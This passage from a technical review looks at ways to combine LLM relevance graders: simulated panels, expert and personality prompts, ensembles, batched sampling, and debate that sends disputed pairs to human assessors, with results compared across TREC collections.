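The last column uses the formula k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) applies to panels of separate models. The formula assumes that all raters have the same error variance. Even separate models can have strongly correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), panels of up to nine models were worth at most about 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Thomas and colleagues did not measure the correlation among their five simulated raters, so the 0.8 is only an illustration.

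The formula covers only errors that vary from page to page. Averaging doesn't shrink a bias that all the raters share. If every rater grades pages 0.4 too high, the average is also 0.4 too high, however many raters there are.

Two studies of simulated survey answers show both limits in practice, although they used repeated calls. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), the errors of two runs of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, and averaging the runs improved on the better one by only 1% to 3%. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compares the average of twenty repeated queries with a single query. Their errors differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, because most of the error was bias that every query shared.

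The formula explains why a simulated panel gains little, but not why it made the labels worse. Averaging equally accurate raters with correlated errors should still give a result at least as accurate as one of them, so something else must have lowered kappa.

### Possible causes of the loss

The increase in missed relevant pages may be partly due to how Thomas and colleagues turned averages into yes/no labels. If four raters give a page a 1 and one gives it a 0, the average is 0.8. A majority vote would accept the page, but a cut-off of 1 would reject it because of the one dissenting rater. Thomas and colleagues describe binarising as merging "relevant" with "highly relevant", which leaves unclear whether 0.8 counts as relevant. A strict cut-off would be consistent with the increase.

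Their other measure of document scores, the area under the curve (AUC), gives this explanation some support. AUC is the chance that the model scores a relevant page above an irrelevant one, and it depends less on the cut-off than kappa does. In the prompts with aspects, the panel lowered AUC by only 0.03 on average, while kappa fell by 0.17. For the best prompt, AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.82. GPT-4 still put the pages in nearly the same order, so much of the loss in kappa may have come from where the cut-off fell. The cut-off probably explains only part of the loss, because AUC fell in all 16 pairs, and by slightly more in the prompts without aspects.

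Another possibility is that asking for five raters changes the model's scores. GPT-4 may have predicted what a group of ordinary raters would write, including their mistakes and disagreements, instead of giving its own best judgment. Comparing only the first simulated rater's scores with the assessors' would test this. If that rater agreed with the assessors less than a single grader did, the request itself would be lowering agreement, but if it agreed just as well, the loss would have to come from the later raters or the averaging.

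All 32 prompts, with or without a panel, told the model to write scores without reasons, so the ban on reasoning can't explain the loss by itself. But it may have made the panel less useful, since the raters had no arguments that could lead them to different scores. Thomas and colleagues did not test a panel whose raters explain their scores.

The experiment also used only one wording for the panel, with one model and one set of pages. This wording did harm in all 16 pairs, which cover every combination of the other features. But paraphrasing alone changed the kappa of the best prompt considerably, so a different description of the panel might have done better.

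Most later relevance studies leave out the panel. UMBRELA has no panel, and neither does the Thomas prompt that Keller and colleagues ran on eleven newer models. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) also adapts that prompt. Most of the evidence on simulated panels for relevance therefore comes from one 2023 model, and the tests on newer models used other tasks.

### Several estimates in one response on newer models

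The closest recent test is Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). Jhang asked models for either one estimate or five weighted estimates in a single response, then averaged the five. The main experiment covered six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one estimate, it gave 2%. Asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights that produced an average of 1.9%. The five numbers rise in order around the original answer, and look more like a range around one estimate than five separate estimates.

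Jhang found no consistent benefit. In one test, the model learned that an event had happened and then estimated how likely the event was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points, the only effect clearly larger than the threshold set in advance. The same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

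The average of five estimates can reach 100% only if every estimate is 100%, so any difference among them keeps it below 100%. Likewise, a page rated on a scale of 0 to 2 can average 2 only if all five raters give it a 2.

A follow-up by Jhang supports the idea that the request itself can change the estimates. Asking a model to attach weights to its estimates raised its error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. The increase came from what the model wrote in response to the longer request, since using the weights instead of a simple average changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

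The order of the output may also matter. In a small pilot with GPT-4o mini, the average error on probability problems written as stories was 10.9 points with one estimate and 19.3 with five. The error was 7.3 points when the model gave a single answer first and then five estimates in ascending order. The pilot had only four such problems, so the result only justifies testing a relevance prompt in which the model gives one overall label before the individual graders' labels.

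*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three reasoning models on competition mathematics, using either independent attempts or a sequence in which each attempt could draw on earlier ones. Independent attempts with a majority vote did better. In mathematics, unlike in relevance judging, a model can discover an error by working through the problem again, but even there seeing earlier attempts did not make up for the loss of independence.

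Simulating many people in one response can work better than prompting for each person separately when the aim is to reproduce the variety of their answers. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compares predictions of where people click first on a web page, made either with a single prompt that simulated the whole population or with a separate prompt for each persona. The separately prompted personas almost always chose the same option, averaging 1.16 different choices per task, and they matched the real clicks less well in 96% of the tasks. A model that writes all the answers together can vary them because the earlier answers are in its context. This may help researchers estimate how much assessors would disagree about a page, but it adds no evidence about which label is correct.

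### Multi-expert prompting

The five raters in the Thomas prompt are unnamed, have no special knowledge and don't discuss the page. Multi-expert prompting usually gives the experts different roles, and some versions have them respond to each other. The best-known version that takes place within a single response is Solo Performance Prompting, from *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023). The model first names people who could help with the task, then simulates a discussion in which they share what they know, a lead assistant drafts an answer, and the others criticise it until everyone is satisfied.

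With GPT-4, this improved scores on all the tasks they tested:

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Solo Performance Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story that includes answers to 5 trivia questions | 74.6 | 67.1 | 79.9 |
| Story that includes answers to 10 trivia questions | 77.0 | 68.5 | 84.7 |
| Word-guessing game | 75.4 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 57.7 | 65.8 | 68.3 |

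GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not benefit from simulating several people in one prompt. GPT-4 did worse on every task when a generic "Expert" replaced the task-specific people, and the unnamed raters in the Thomas prompt are closer to that generic version. Some of the gain may also come from the two worked examples in GPT-4's prompt, since removing one of them lowered the scores.

A similar method generates each expert's answer in a separate call, then merges the answers in a single response. In *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) had the model list the points most experts agreed on, resolve the conflicts between experts, add useful points that only one expert had made, and write a combined answer. The model then chose the best of the combined and individual answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common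 misconceptions, GPT-3.5's answers were truthful 89% of the time with three experts and 81% with an earlier method that used one expert.

Much of the gain came from how the model merged the answers. When the prompt just asked it to combine them, the score was 82%. Adding experts didn't always help, and the score fell to 86% with five and 85% with ten. Do and colleagues note that their merging steps may be unnecessary for short answers such as true or false. A relevance label is even shorter, and a score has no separate points to merge unless each expert also writes a reason.

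The wider evidence for personas is uneven. *Principled Personas* (2025) reviews 21 papers that used them to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some had no comparison without a persona. In the survey experiment from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, averaging the answers of sixteen personas gave no consistent gain. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth about 23 real respondents when requested directly and 22 with the personas, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 20 to 16 with the personas.

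These methods help most when an expert role leads the model to recall a missing fact or correct a draft. A relevance grader already has the page but often lacks information about what the searcher wanted. Simulating a panel of searchers with different intents might therefore work better than simulating a panel of raters. For the query "dog day afternoon meaning", one searcher could want to understand the phrase and another the film. Their scores would show that the label depends on the intent, but averaging those scores would give the page a middling grade that might suit neither searcher.

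## Combining graders run in separate calls

An ensemble gets each label from a separate call, so no grader can copy another's score. This removes one cause of the correlated errors in a simulated panel. But the graders still share the query and the document, and often the model and the instructions. The gain from an ensemble depends on what differs between the calls.

### What each kind of ensemble can correct

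| What differs between calls | Errors that averaging can reduce | Errors that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling only | Chance variation in one model's answers to one prompt | Anything the model gets wrong consistently |
| Wording of the prompt | Unusual strictness or a misreading caused by one wording | The model's gaps in knowledge and its general leniency |
| Expert role or personality | Neglect of something that another role would consider | The same gaps, since one model plays every role |
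| Model | One model's unusual strictness or missing knowledge | Mistakes that the models have in common |

Repeated sampling can separate passages that have the same written label. Passages A and B from the discussion of label probabilities both had a written label of 2, but A had the higher expected relevance. If the model picks labels at random according to its probabilities, one call per passage scores A higher 57% of the time, ties them 29% of the time and scores B higher 14% of the time. With the average of 15 calls per passage, A scores higher about 98% of the time.

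The average label from repeated calls with an identical prompt approaches the expected relevance. If the model's label probabilities are available and it doesn't reason before answering, a single call is enough to calculate that value. Repeating the prompt at temperature zero also adds almost nothing.

Mixing models can correct one model's bias. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on whether answers satisfy a list of assertions. Gemini was the strictest and disagreed with Claude on 22% of the assertions, which left GPT-5.4 with the deciding vote. When only Gemini rejects an answer, a majority vote overrules the rejection, while an average would keep a third of its effect.

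### Mean, median and majority

Suppose five graders give a passage 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3 on the Deep Learning scale. The mean is 1.8, which rounds to 2, so the passage counts as relevant at TREC's cut-off. The median and the most common label are both 1, so under either of those rules it doesn't. Other sets of labels behave differently:

| Five labels | Mean | Mean, rounded | Median | Most common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
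| 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 and 3 tie |

If more than half of the graders choose the same label, the median is that label. The median and the most common label can therefore differ only when no label has a majority. Five yes/no labels always produce a majority, so the median, the most common label and the mean with a cut-off of one half all give the same result.

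In the last row, three of the five graders rate the passage relevant, but the final label depends on how the rule breaks ties. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling text with eleven models, takes the first tied label in sorted order, which would make this passage a 0.

The protocol uses majority voting because it is easy to interpret and needs no training data. It also cites studies in which majority voting beat more complex methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly good labellers. One of those methods, Dawid-Skene, estimates each labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement. In its standard form it assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently, so it can underestimate the error rates of models that share a bias.

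The mean is more useful for ranking documents. Five labels from 0 to 3 have 16 possible means, so fewer documents tie.

### Repeated sampling in batches

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies self-consistency, which means repeating a task and merging the answers, to batches of passages. The model receives a query and a batch of passages and grades each one using UMBRELA's four definitions. It does this up to 15 times at temperature 1, and a passage's score is the mean of its grades. In the version that worked best, a program shuffles all the passages before each round and splits them into new batches, so each passage appears in a different position and among different neighbours each time.

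They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro on Deep Learning 2019, on a TREC collection about Covid, and on a private collection of 100 legal queries. The table shows GPT-4o's nDCG@10, in percent, for ranking 90 passages per query. Each cell gives the result with one grade per passage, then with 15.

| Passages per call | Legal search | Deep Learning 2019 | Covid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
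| 1 | 44.9 / 46.8 | 69.8 / 73.6 | 78.9 / 80.1 |
| 30, shuffled | 43.8 / 51.3 | 70.7 / 76.3 | 79.8 / 86.1 |
| 30, fixed order | 43.6 / 47.1 | 72.3 / 71.0 | 82.9 / 83.8 |
| 90, shuffled | 29.0 / 45.1 | 55.4 / 73.0 | 63.3 / 82.6 |

On legal search, judging passages in shuffled batches over 15 rounds gained 7.5 points, while judging them one at a time 15 times gained only 1.9. Shuffling accounts for much of the difference. The models tended to give higher scores to passages at the start of a batch. A fixed order repeats that error in every round, while shuffling varies it so that averaging can reduce it. In batches of 90, the models could hardly tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end of the batch, and 15 rounds only partly corrected this.

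With Claude Sonnet 3 on the same legal task, judging passages one by one outperformed batching, scoring 43.5 compared with 41.3 for the best batched method after 15 rounds.

Korikov and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores separate relevant from irrelevant passages, and found that the advantage of batching depended on the collection. For GPT-4o with 15 grades per passage, the area on legal search was 0.36 with shuffled batches of 30 and 0.29 with single passages. On Deep Learning 2019, the areas were 0.52 and 0.51. The researchers report no kappas, so it is unclear whether batching brings the labels closer to the assessors' grades.

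Batching can also make a passage's grade depend on the passages around it, so adding documents from new runs to a test collection's pool could change the labels of documents already in it.

### Experts who write their own criteria

MCRanker gives each grader a different identity and lets it decide what to look for. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Criteria On-the-Fly to Improve Pointwise LLM Rankers*, built it with GPT-4 for ranking search results. It has four steps:

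1. GPT-4 reads the query and recruits people who might have asked it or know about it. For a query about the best masks against Covid-19, it chose a health professional and a concerned citizen. The program always adds an "NLP scientist", an expert in analysing text, because GPT-4 never recruited one by itself.
2. Each team member writes a list of weighted criteria for the query. The scientist's list included topic relevance and keyword matches, while the health professional's focused on specific information about masks.
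3. Each member scores every passage from 0 to 10 in a separate call, using only its own criteria and giving no reasons.
4. A program adds up the scores and ranks the passages by the total.

Guo and colleagues describe two other ways to merge the scores. One ranks the passages separately for each member and adds up the reciprocals of the ranks, so first place is worth 1 and fourth place 0.25. The other gives the members' scores and ranks to GPT-4, which decides on an overall score.

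They re-ranked the top 100 results of a word-matching search on eight datasets. The table gives average nDCG@10 in percent, using the default method of adding up scores.

| Grader | nDCG@10 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 without experts or criteria | 47.75 |
| NLP scientist | 49.14 |
| One recruit | 49.28 |
| Two recruits | 50.26 |
| NLP scientist and one recruit | 51.24 |
| NLP scientist and two recruits | 51.42 |

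The full team gained 3.67 points. A single expert with criteria gained about 1.4, so more than a third of the improvement didn't need an ensemble. The choice of team members also mattered. The scientist and one recruit scored about a point higher than two recruits, with the same number of scoring calls. Guo and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 tends to recruit people whose expertise is close to the query, which makes the recruits similar to each other. Adding a third member to the better pair raised the average by 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

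The largest gain, from 25.2 to 32.5, came on Touché, whose arguments on controversial questions may suit a team with several points of view. But expected relevance, Zhuang and colleagues' method based on label probabilities, averaged 50.22 on the same eight datasets with a Google model and no team of experts. MCRanker averaged 1.2 points higher but did worse on two of the datasets.

A total from 0 to 30 is enough to rank passages, but turning it into a relevance grade would require thresholds, preferably chosen with human labels. Guo and colleagues did not measure agreement with human grades, so MCRanker's gain in ranking may not carry over to labelling.

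### Graders with personalities

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, gave models roles based on personality rather than expertise. They wrote ten prompts, one for the high and one for the low end of each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For low agreeableness, for example, they told the model to be sceptical, blunt and willing to point out flaws. Five models graded passages from Deep Learning 2019 and 2020 and from LLMJudge with each personality and with none. In a further call, the model rated its confidence in each label from 0 to 100.

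Low agreeableness raised kappa modestly for every model on every collection. With UMBRELA's prompt, DeepSeek V3's kappa on LLMJudge rose from 0.28 to 0.31, and GPT-4o mini's on Deep Learning 2019 rose from 0.25 to 0.28. High agreeableness seldom helped. The effects of other traits depended more on the model. High conscientiousness, for example, helped GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 but did little for Llama-3-8B.

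Chen and colleagues suggest that a disagreeable grader applies a stricter standard of relevance, and that this corrects the models' tendency to overrate. This would fit Zhang and Li's finding that tone mostly changes a model's strictness. If so, low agreeableness should lower kappa for a model that is already too strict.

The effects on confidence are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues score a grader on how low its confidence is when it is wrong and how high it is when it is right, then combine the two scores with a harmonic mean. The grader prompted to have low conscientiousness, described as a casual attitude, scored better on this combined measure than the grader without a personality in all 24 comparisons.

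A grader can raise that score by reporting lower confidence on every label. If its average confidence is 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, the score is the harmonic mean of 0.95 and 0.10 (one minus 0.90), which is 0.18. Lowering every rating by 30 points changes the two parts to 0.65 and 0.40 and raises the score to 0.50, although the ratings are no better at separating right labels from wrong ones. Low conscientiousness lowered the models' confidence in correct labels as well as incorrect ones, so its higher score may reflect lower confidence overall more than a better ability to detect wrong labels.

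Chen and colleagues combined the graders with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. They used 4,304 pairs from Deep Learning 2021 and trained the forest on a tenth of the human labels. Its inputs were the labels and confidence ratings from all eleven versions of a model. The table shows kappa on four grades with UMBRELA's prompt.

| Model | Best single version | Forest, labels only | Forest, labels and confidence |
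| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.343 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.114 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.372 |

For the two stronger models, combining the eleven labels added at most 0.01, and the confidence ratings added slightly more. Llama's kappa more than doubled, but the comparison favours the forest because it was trained on about 430 human labels and could learn, for example, that a 2 from Llama usually corresponds to a human 1. The researchers did not train a forest on one version's label and confidence, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the eleven personalities.

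### Several prompts or several small models

JudgeBlender, by Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), was designed for relevance labels. Its PromptBlender version runs several prompts on one model, and its LLMBlender version combines several small open models. The final label comes from a majority vote or an average. On data from the LLMJudge contest, JudgeBlender was competitive with the best entries and with graders that use a single large model such as GPT-4. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that very large models are often unnecessary for this work. The result mainly supports using small models for reasons of cost and access, since it doesn't show that several of them judge better than one large model.

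Studies of other labelling tasks suggest that voting brings modest gains. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders using Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. The models' majority vote scored 0.07 higher against individual coders than the average single model did. Comparing single models with the coders' majority label instead of with individual coders raised agreement by 0.08. An ensemble can therefore look better partly because it is compared with a less noisy human reference.

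Training on human labels can also help more than adding models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight models was right about half the time on questions with three possible answers. A single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did better.

### The number of calls

For one query with 90 passages, the methods require these numbers of calls:

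| Method | Calls | Times a model reads each passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One grader, one passage per call | 90 | 1 |
| Five samples, prompts or models | 450 | 5 |
| MCRanker with three experts | 274 | 3 |
| Eleven personalities with confidence ratings | 1,980 | 22 |
| Fifteen samples, one passage per call | 1,350 | 15 |
| Fifteen rounds in batches of 30 | 45 | 15 |

MCRanker needs one call to recruit the team, three to write the criteria and 270 to score the passages. Having GPT-4 merge the scores would add another 90 calls.

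Batching produces 15 grades per passage with half the calls needed to grade each passage once on its own. On legal search, Korikov and colleagues found that collecting 15 grades per passage took 15.3 times as long when passages were judged one at a time as when they were batched. But the number of calls is a poor guide to price when providers charge by the amount of text. With batching, the model still reads every passage 15 times, and the savings come mainly from repeating the instructions less often. Five calls to a small model may also cost less than one call to a large model, which is one argument for JudgeBlender.

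### Models that agree with one another

Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025) compared eight LLM graders on TREC's Deep Learning and retrieval-augmented generation tracks and found that the graders agreed with one another more than with human assessors. Keller and colleagues cite this finding as a sign that machine labels may give a biased picture of relevance.

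If two graders each get 80% of yes/no labels right and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pairs, which is less than the 80% on which each agrees with the correct label. So if the standard is correct, graders that agree with each other more than with the standard must share some errors.

Models that share no bias can still agree with each other more often than with human assessors if the assessors make more mistakes. Suppose the labels are binary, the models are right 90% of the time, the assessors are right 75% of the time, and all the mistakes are independent. Two models then agree on 82% of pairs, while a model and an assessor agree on only 70%.

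Agreement between people helps to separate the two explanations. In the second case, two assessors would agree on only 62.5% of pairs, less often than an assessor and a model. *NormasTCU* found the opposite. Even the two auditors who agreed least with each other agreed more than any model did with any auditor. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that, in essay grading, people almost always agreed more with other people than with models, and models agreed much more with other models than with people. Noisy human grades alone can't explain these results.

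On Deep Learning 2019, by contrast, GPT-4o's yes/no labels agreed with NIST's at a kappa of 0.50, while the new annotators recruited by Parry and colleagues reached about 0.3. The samples differ, so the gap is not exact, but models and assessors probably disagree on that collection partly because each assessor interprets short queries in their own way.

Shared errors are well documented in other kinds of judging. In the main test of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. No voting rule can recover the right answer for those items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten gave the same verdict. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did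 not remove the shared errors.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that going from one judge to five brought scores closer to human ones, but where all the models missed what people valued, their average missed it too. The paper also describes a comparison that makes ensembles look too good. A five-model average appeared to beat a human rater on every rubric when the researchers compared it with the average of three people but compared each person with only one colleague. When they compared both with the same two-person average, people did better than the ensemble on the subjective rubrics.

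Before paying for more graders, a team can run the candidate models on a sample of human-labeled pairs and check which ones make different mistakes. A less accurate model may be worth adding if its mistakes differ from the others', while a second strong model that fails on the same pairs adds little.

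## Letting graders debate and passing disputed pairs to people

When graders in an ensemble disagree, a vote still produces a label, but the disagreement suggests the pair is hard. A team with a small budget for human assessors can spend it on such pairs and accept the machine labels for the rest. This saves work only if the method for choosing pairs finds the ones the graders get wrong.

### Low confidence and disagreement

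A program can choose which pairs to send to people by using a grader's confidence or disagreement between graders. A grader that gives "relevant" a probability of 0.55 is closer to changing its answer than one that gives it 0.99, so the program can sort the pairs by confidence and send the lowest to people. This takes one call per pair, but someone has to choose a cut-off or a budget. Checking for disagreement takes at least two calls per pair, but with yes/no labels it needs no cut-off, since two graders either agree or don't.

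A model's confidence is a weak signal for choosing which pairs to pass to people if the model is as sure of its wrong labels as of its right ones, as *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found for relevance. Disagreement between graders doesn't reveal mistakes that they all make.

Items that graders disagree on tend to be difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided human coders. But this means a second person might well disagree with the first about the pairs passed to people, so a single human label is less reliable for those pairs than usual.

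Doubtful cases can also go to another model. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a system that decides which of several judge models to trust in each case, with a guarantee on agreement with people. It often achieved higher precision than the strongest judge alone. Otero and Parapar use rank alone to decide which documents people judge.

### LARA: calibrating confidence with human labels

A model's probabilities can be useful even when they are wrong, as long as they are consistently wrong. Suppose only half of the pairs that a model gives a 0.9 chance of being relevant are in fact relevant. The most doubtful pairs are then the ones near 0.9, and a person who checks the pairs near 0.5 will miss them.

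LARA learns this correction while people are labelling. Takehi and Sakai (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, developed it with Voorhees and a NIST colleague, Ian Soboroff. It works as follows:

1. The model reads every pair once, and a program records the probability of each grade.
2. The program finds the pair with the smallest margin, which is the gap between its two most probable grades.
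3. A person labels that pair.
4. A logistic regression, fitted to all the human labels so far, converts the model's probabilities into calibrated ones. These give every remaining pair a new margin.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then gives each remaining pair its most probable grade after calibration.

In the example, a pair with a raw probability of 0.9 has a margin of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its label appears reliable. But its calibrated probability is 0.5, which gives a margin of 0, so the pair goes to a person. A pair with a raw probability of 0.8 might have a calibrated probability of 0.3. LARA would label that pair not relevant without a person reading it, even though its raw probability favored relevance.

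With yes/no labels, the pair with the smallest margin also has the highest chance of a wrong label. This isn't always true with three grades. A pair with probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has a margin of 0 and a 50% chance of error, while one with 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28 has a margin of 0.08 and a 60% chance of error.

Takehi and Sakai simulated the process with Llama-3.1-70B on four TREC collections, using the existing labels as the assessors' answers. They ranked the runs by the mixed labels and computed Kendall's tau between this ranking and the one from the full set of human labels. The table shows tau for TREC-8, which has 131 runs in this experiment.

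| Source of the labels | 170 human labels (0.2%) | 2,713 (3.1%) | 10,854 (12.5%) | 43,415 (50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only, from the top of each run | 0.547 | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.982 |
| Model only | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Model, with people judging random pairs | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.898 |
| Model, with people judging the smallest raw margins | 0.789 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.912 |
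| LARA | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.977 |

With 170 human labels, LARA raised tau by 0.057, while the same number of labels chosen by raw margin raised it by 0.001. That is too few labels to change the ranking much directly, so most of the gain must come from calibration, which corrects the labels of pairs that nobody checked. LARA also reduced the largest drop in a single run's rank, from 99 places with the model's labels alone to 36 with 2,713 human labels.

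The gains are smaller when the model's labels need little correction. On TREC-Robust 2004 and a Covid collection, the model alone already reached a tau of about 0.95, and human labels for 3.1% of the pairs added less than 0.01. Calibration also can't make up for a weak model. With Llama-3.1-8B on TREC-7, LARA used the same share of human labels to raise tau from 0.578 to 0.746, but people working alone reached 0.838.

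Changing the prompt can matter as much as adding hundreds of human labels. A version of the Thomas prompt raised the model-only tau on TREC-8 from 0.788 to 0.871, about what LARA achieved with the original prompt and 678 human labels. On TREC-7, the same change lowered tau from 0.861 to 0.846. A team building a new collection can't know in advance which prompt will suit it, which is a good reason to calibrate.

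Since TREC assessors judge their own topics, choosing pairs from all topics at once would require every assessor to be available throughout. Takehi and Sakai therefore also tried giving each topic its own share of the budget, which did about as well or slightly better, and the table uses that version. LARA gives people the doubtful pairs to judge, so agreement on those pairs would understate the model's accuracy on the rest. A team that wants to measure accuracy needs a separate random sample.

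### DREAM: two graders with opposite starting positions

DREAM, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, relies on disagreement. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, designed it to find relevant passages that existing test collections had missed. It labels a passage relevant if the passage supports at least one known answer to the query. The graders are two copies of Llama-3.3-70B:

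1. Both copies receive the query, its reference answers, the passage and eight guidelines. One guideline, for example, requires the passage to give the answer directly, without relying on implication or common sense. The prompt also includes a short history in which one copy has called the passage relevant and the other has called it irrelevant.
2. In the first round, each copy responds to the other's position, quotes evidence from the passage, explains its reasoning in up to 100 words and answers yes or no. It can abandon its assigned position immediately.
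3. If the answers match, that is the label and the debate ends.
4. If they differ, each copy reads both explanations and answers again.
5. If they still differ after the second round, three crowd workers read the pair and the debate record, and the majority decides.

Two copies of one model at temperature zero would hardly ever disagree if they didn't start from opposite positions. When their labels match in the first round, the model has reached the same label from both positions.

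Ban and colleagues tested DREAM on 700 pairs, 100 from each of seven datasets. Experts labelled 212 of the pairs relevant and 488 irrelevant. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant passages accepted and the share of irrelevant passages rejected. The figures for LARA and DREAM cover only the pairs that each method labelled without human help.

| Method | Irrelevant rejected | Relevant accepted | Balanced accuracy | Pairs sent to people |
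| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single grader | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LARA | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| LARA | 80.2% | 95.3% | 87.8% | 25% |
| LARA | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 50% |
| DREAM | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Three crowd workers | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |

DREAM has a large advantage over the other automatic methods, but the test put both at a disadvantage. At the 3.5% rate, LARA had only about 25 human labels to learn from, whereas it would have had about 3,000 at the same rate on TREC-8.

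The choice of test pairs seems to put the single grader at a disadvantage. Before any debate, three models, including Llama-3.3-70B with the single grader's own prompt, discarded every passage that all three labeled irrelevant, which cut the pool from 296,053 pairs to 116,622. The test pairs appear to come from this smaller pool, so they leave out the irrelevant passages that were easiest for the single grader to reject. If the discarded passages were all irrelevant and the rest resembled the test pairs, the single grader would reject about 84% of the irrelevant passages in the original pool, and its balanced accuracy would be about 91%, compared with 98% for DREAM.

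It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from debate. Balanced accuracy was already 90.0% with one round and a further Llama call to settle the remaining disputes. In that round, neither copy has read the other's arguments. The single grader had a short prompt that forbade explanations, and none of the ablations gives it DREAM's guidelines or lets it reason. The guidelines and the reasoning might account for much of the gain.

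The 1.4-point lead over crowd workers is too small to mean much. When Ban and colleagues swapped the order of the starting positions, 3.3% of the labels changed and balanced accuracy fell to 93.7%. Because labels changed in both directions, they conclude that order has no detectable effect.

The task is also easier to define than ordinary relevance judging because a reference answer specifies much of what the searcher wanted. Most queries in a new collection have no reference answer. DREAM's labels are yes/no, and extending it to four grades would require deciding which starting positions to assign and whether a 2 against a 3 counts as a dispute. All the automatic methods in the comparison used Llama-3.3-70B, so the ranking of methods might differ with a newer model.

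### More rounds, more graders and mixed models

Ban and colleagues varied the number of rounds, again with a Llama call in place of the crowd workers. Balanced accuracy was 90.0% with one round, 93.3% with two and 93.2% with three. They also changed the graders while keeping two rounds:

| Graders | Irrelevant rejected | Relevant accepted | Balanced accuracy | Pairs sent to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
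| Two Llama | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Four Llama | 97.2% | 91.4% | 94.3% | 11.2% |
| Two Llama and two Qwen | 97.3% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 13.0% |
| Two Qwen | 95.1% | 82.8% | 89.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama for, Qwen against | 95.8% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen for, Llama against | 96.0% | 91.4% | 93.7% | 6.5% |

None of these changes improved balanced accuracy. Raising the temperature to 0.6 lowered it to 93.1%. Ban and colleagues think this is because the explanations became longer and drifted towards "irrelevant". They attribute the results of the mixed pairs to Qwen, which was weaker on this task.

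However, balanced accuracy gives relevant and irrelevant passages equal weight, even though irrelevant ones are usually far more common. With the test's mix of passages, ordinary accuracy would be about 94% for two Llama graders and 95% to 96% for either team of four. The larger teams wrongly accept about 3% of the irrelevant passages, compared with 8% for the two Llama graders. If overrating is the main concern, the larger teams may be preferable, although they send at least three times as many pairs to people.

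### False consensus

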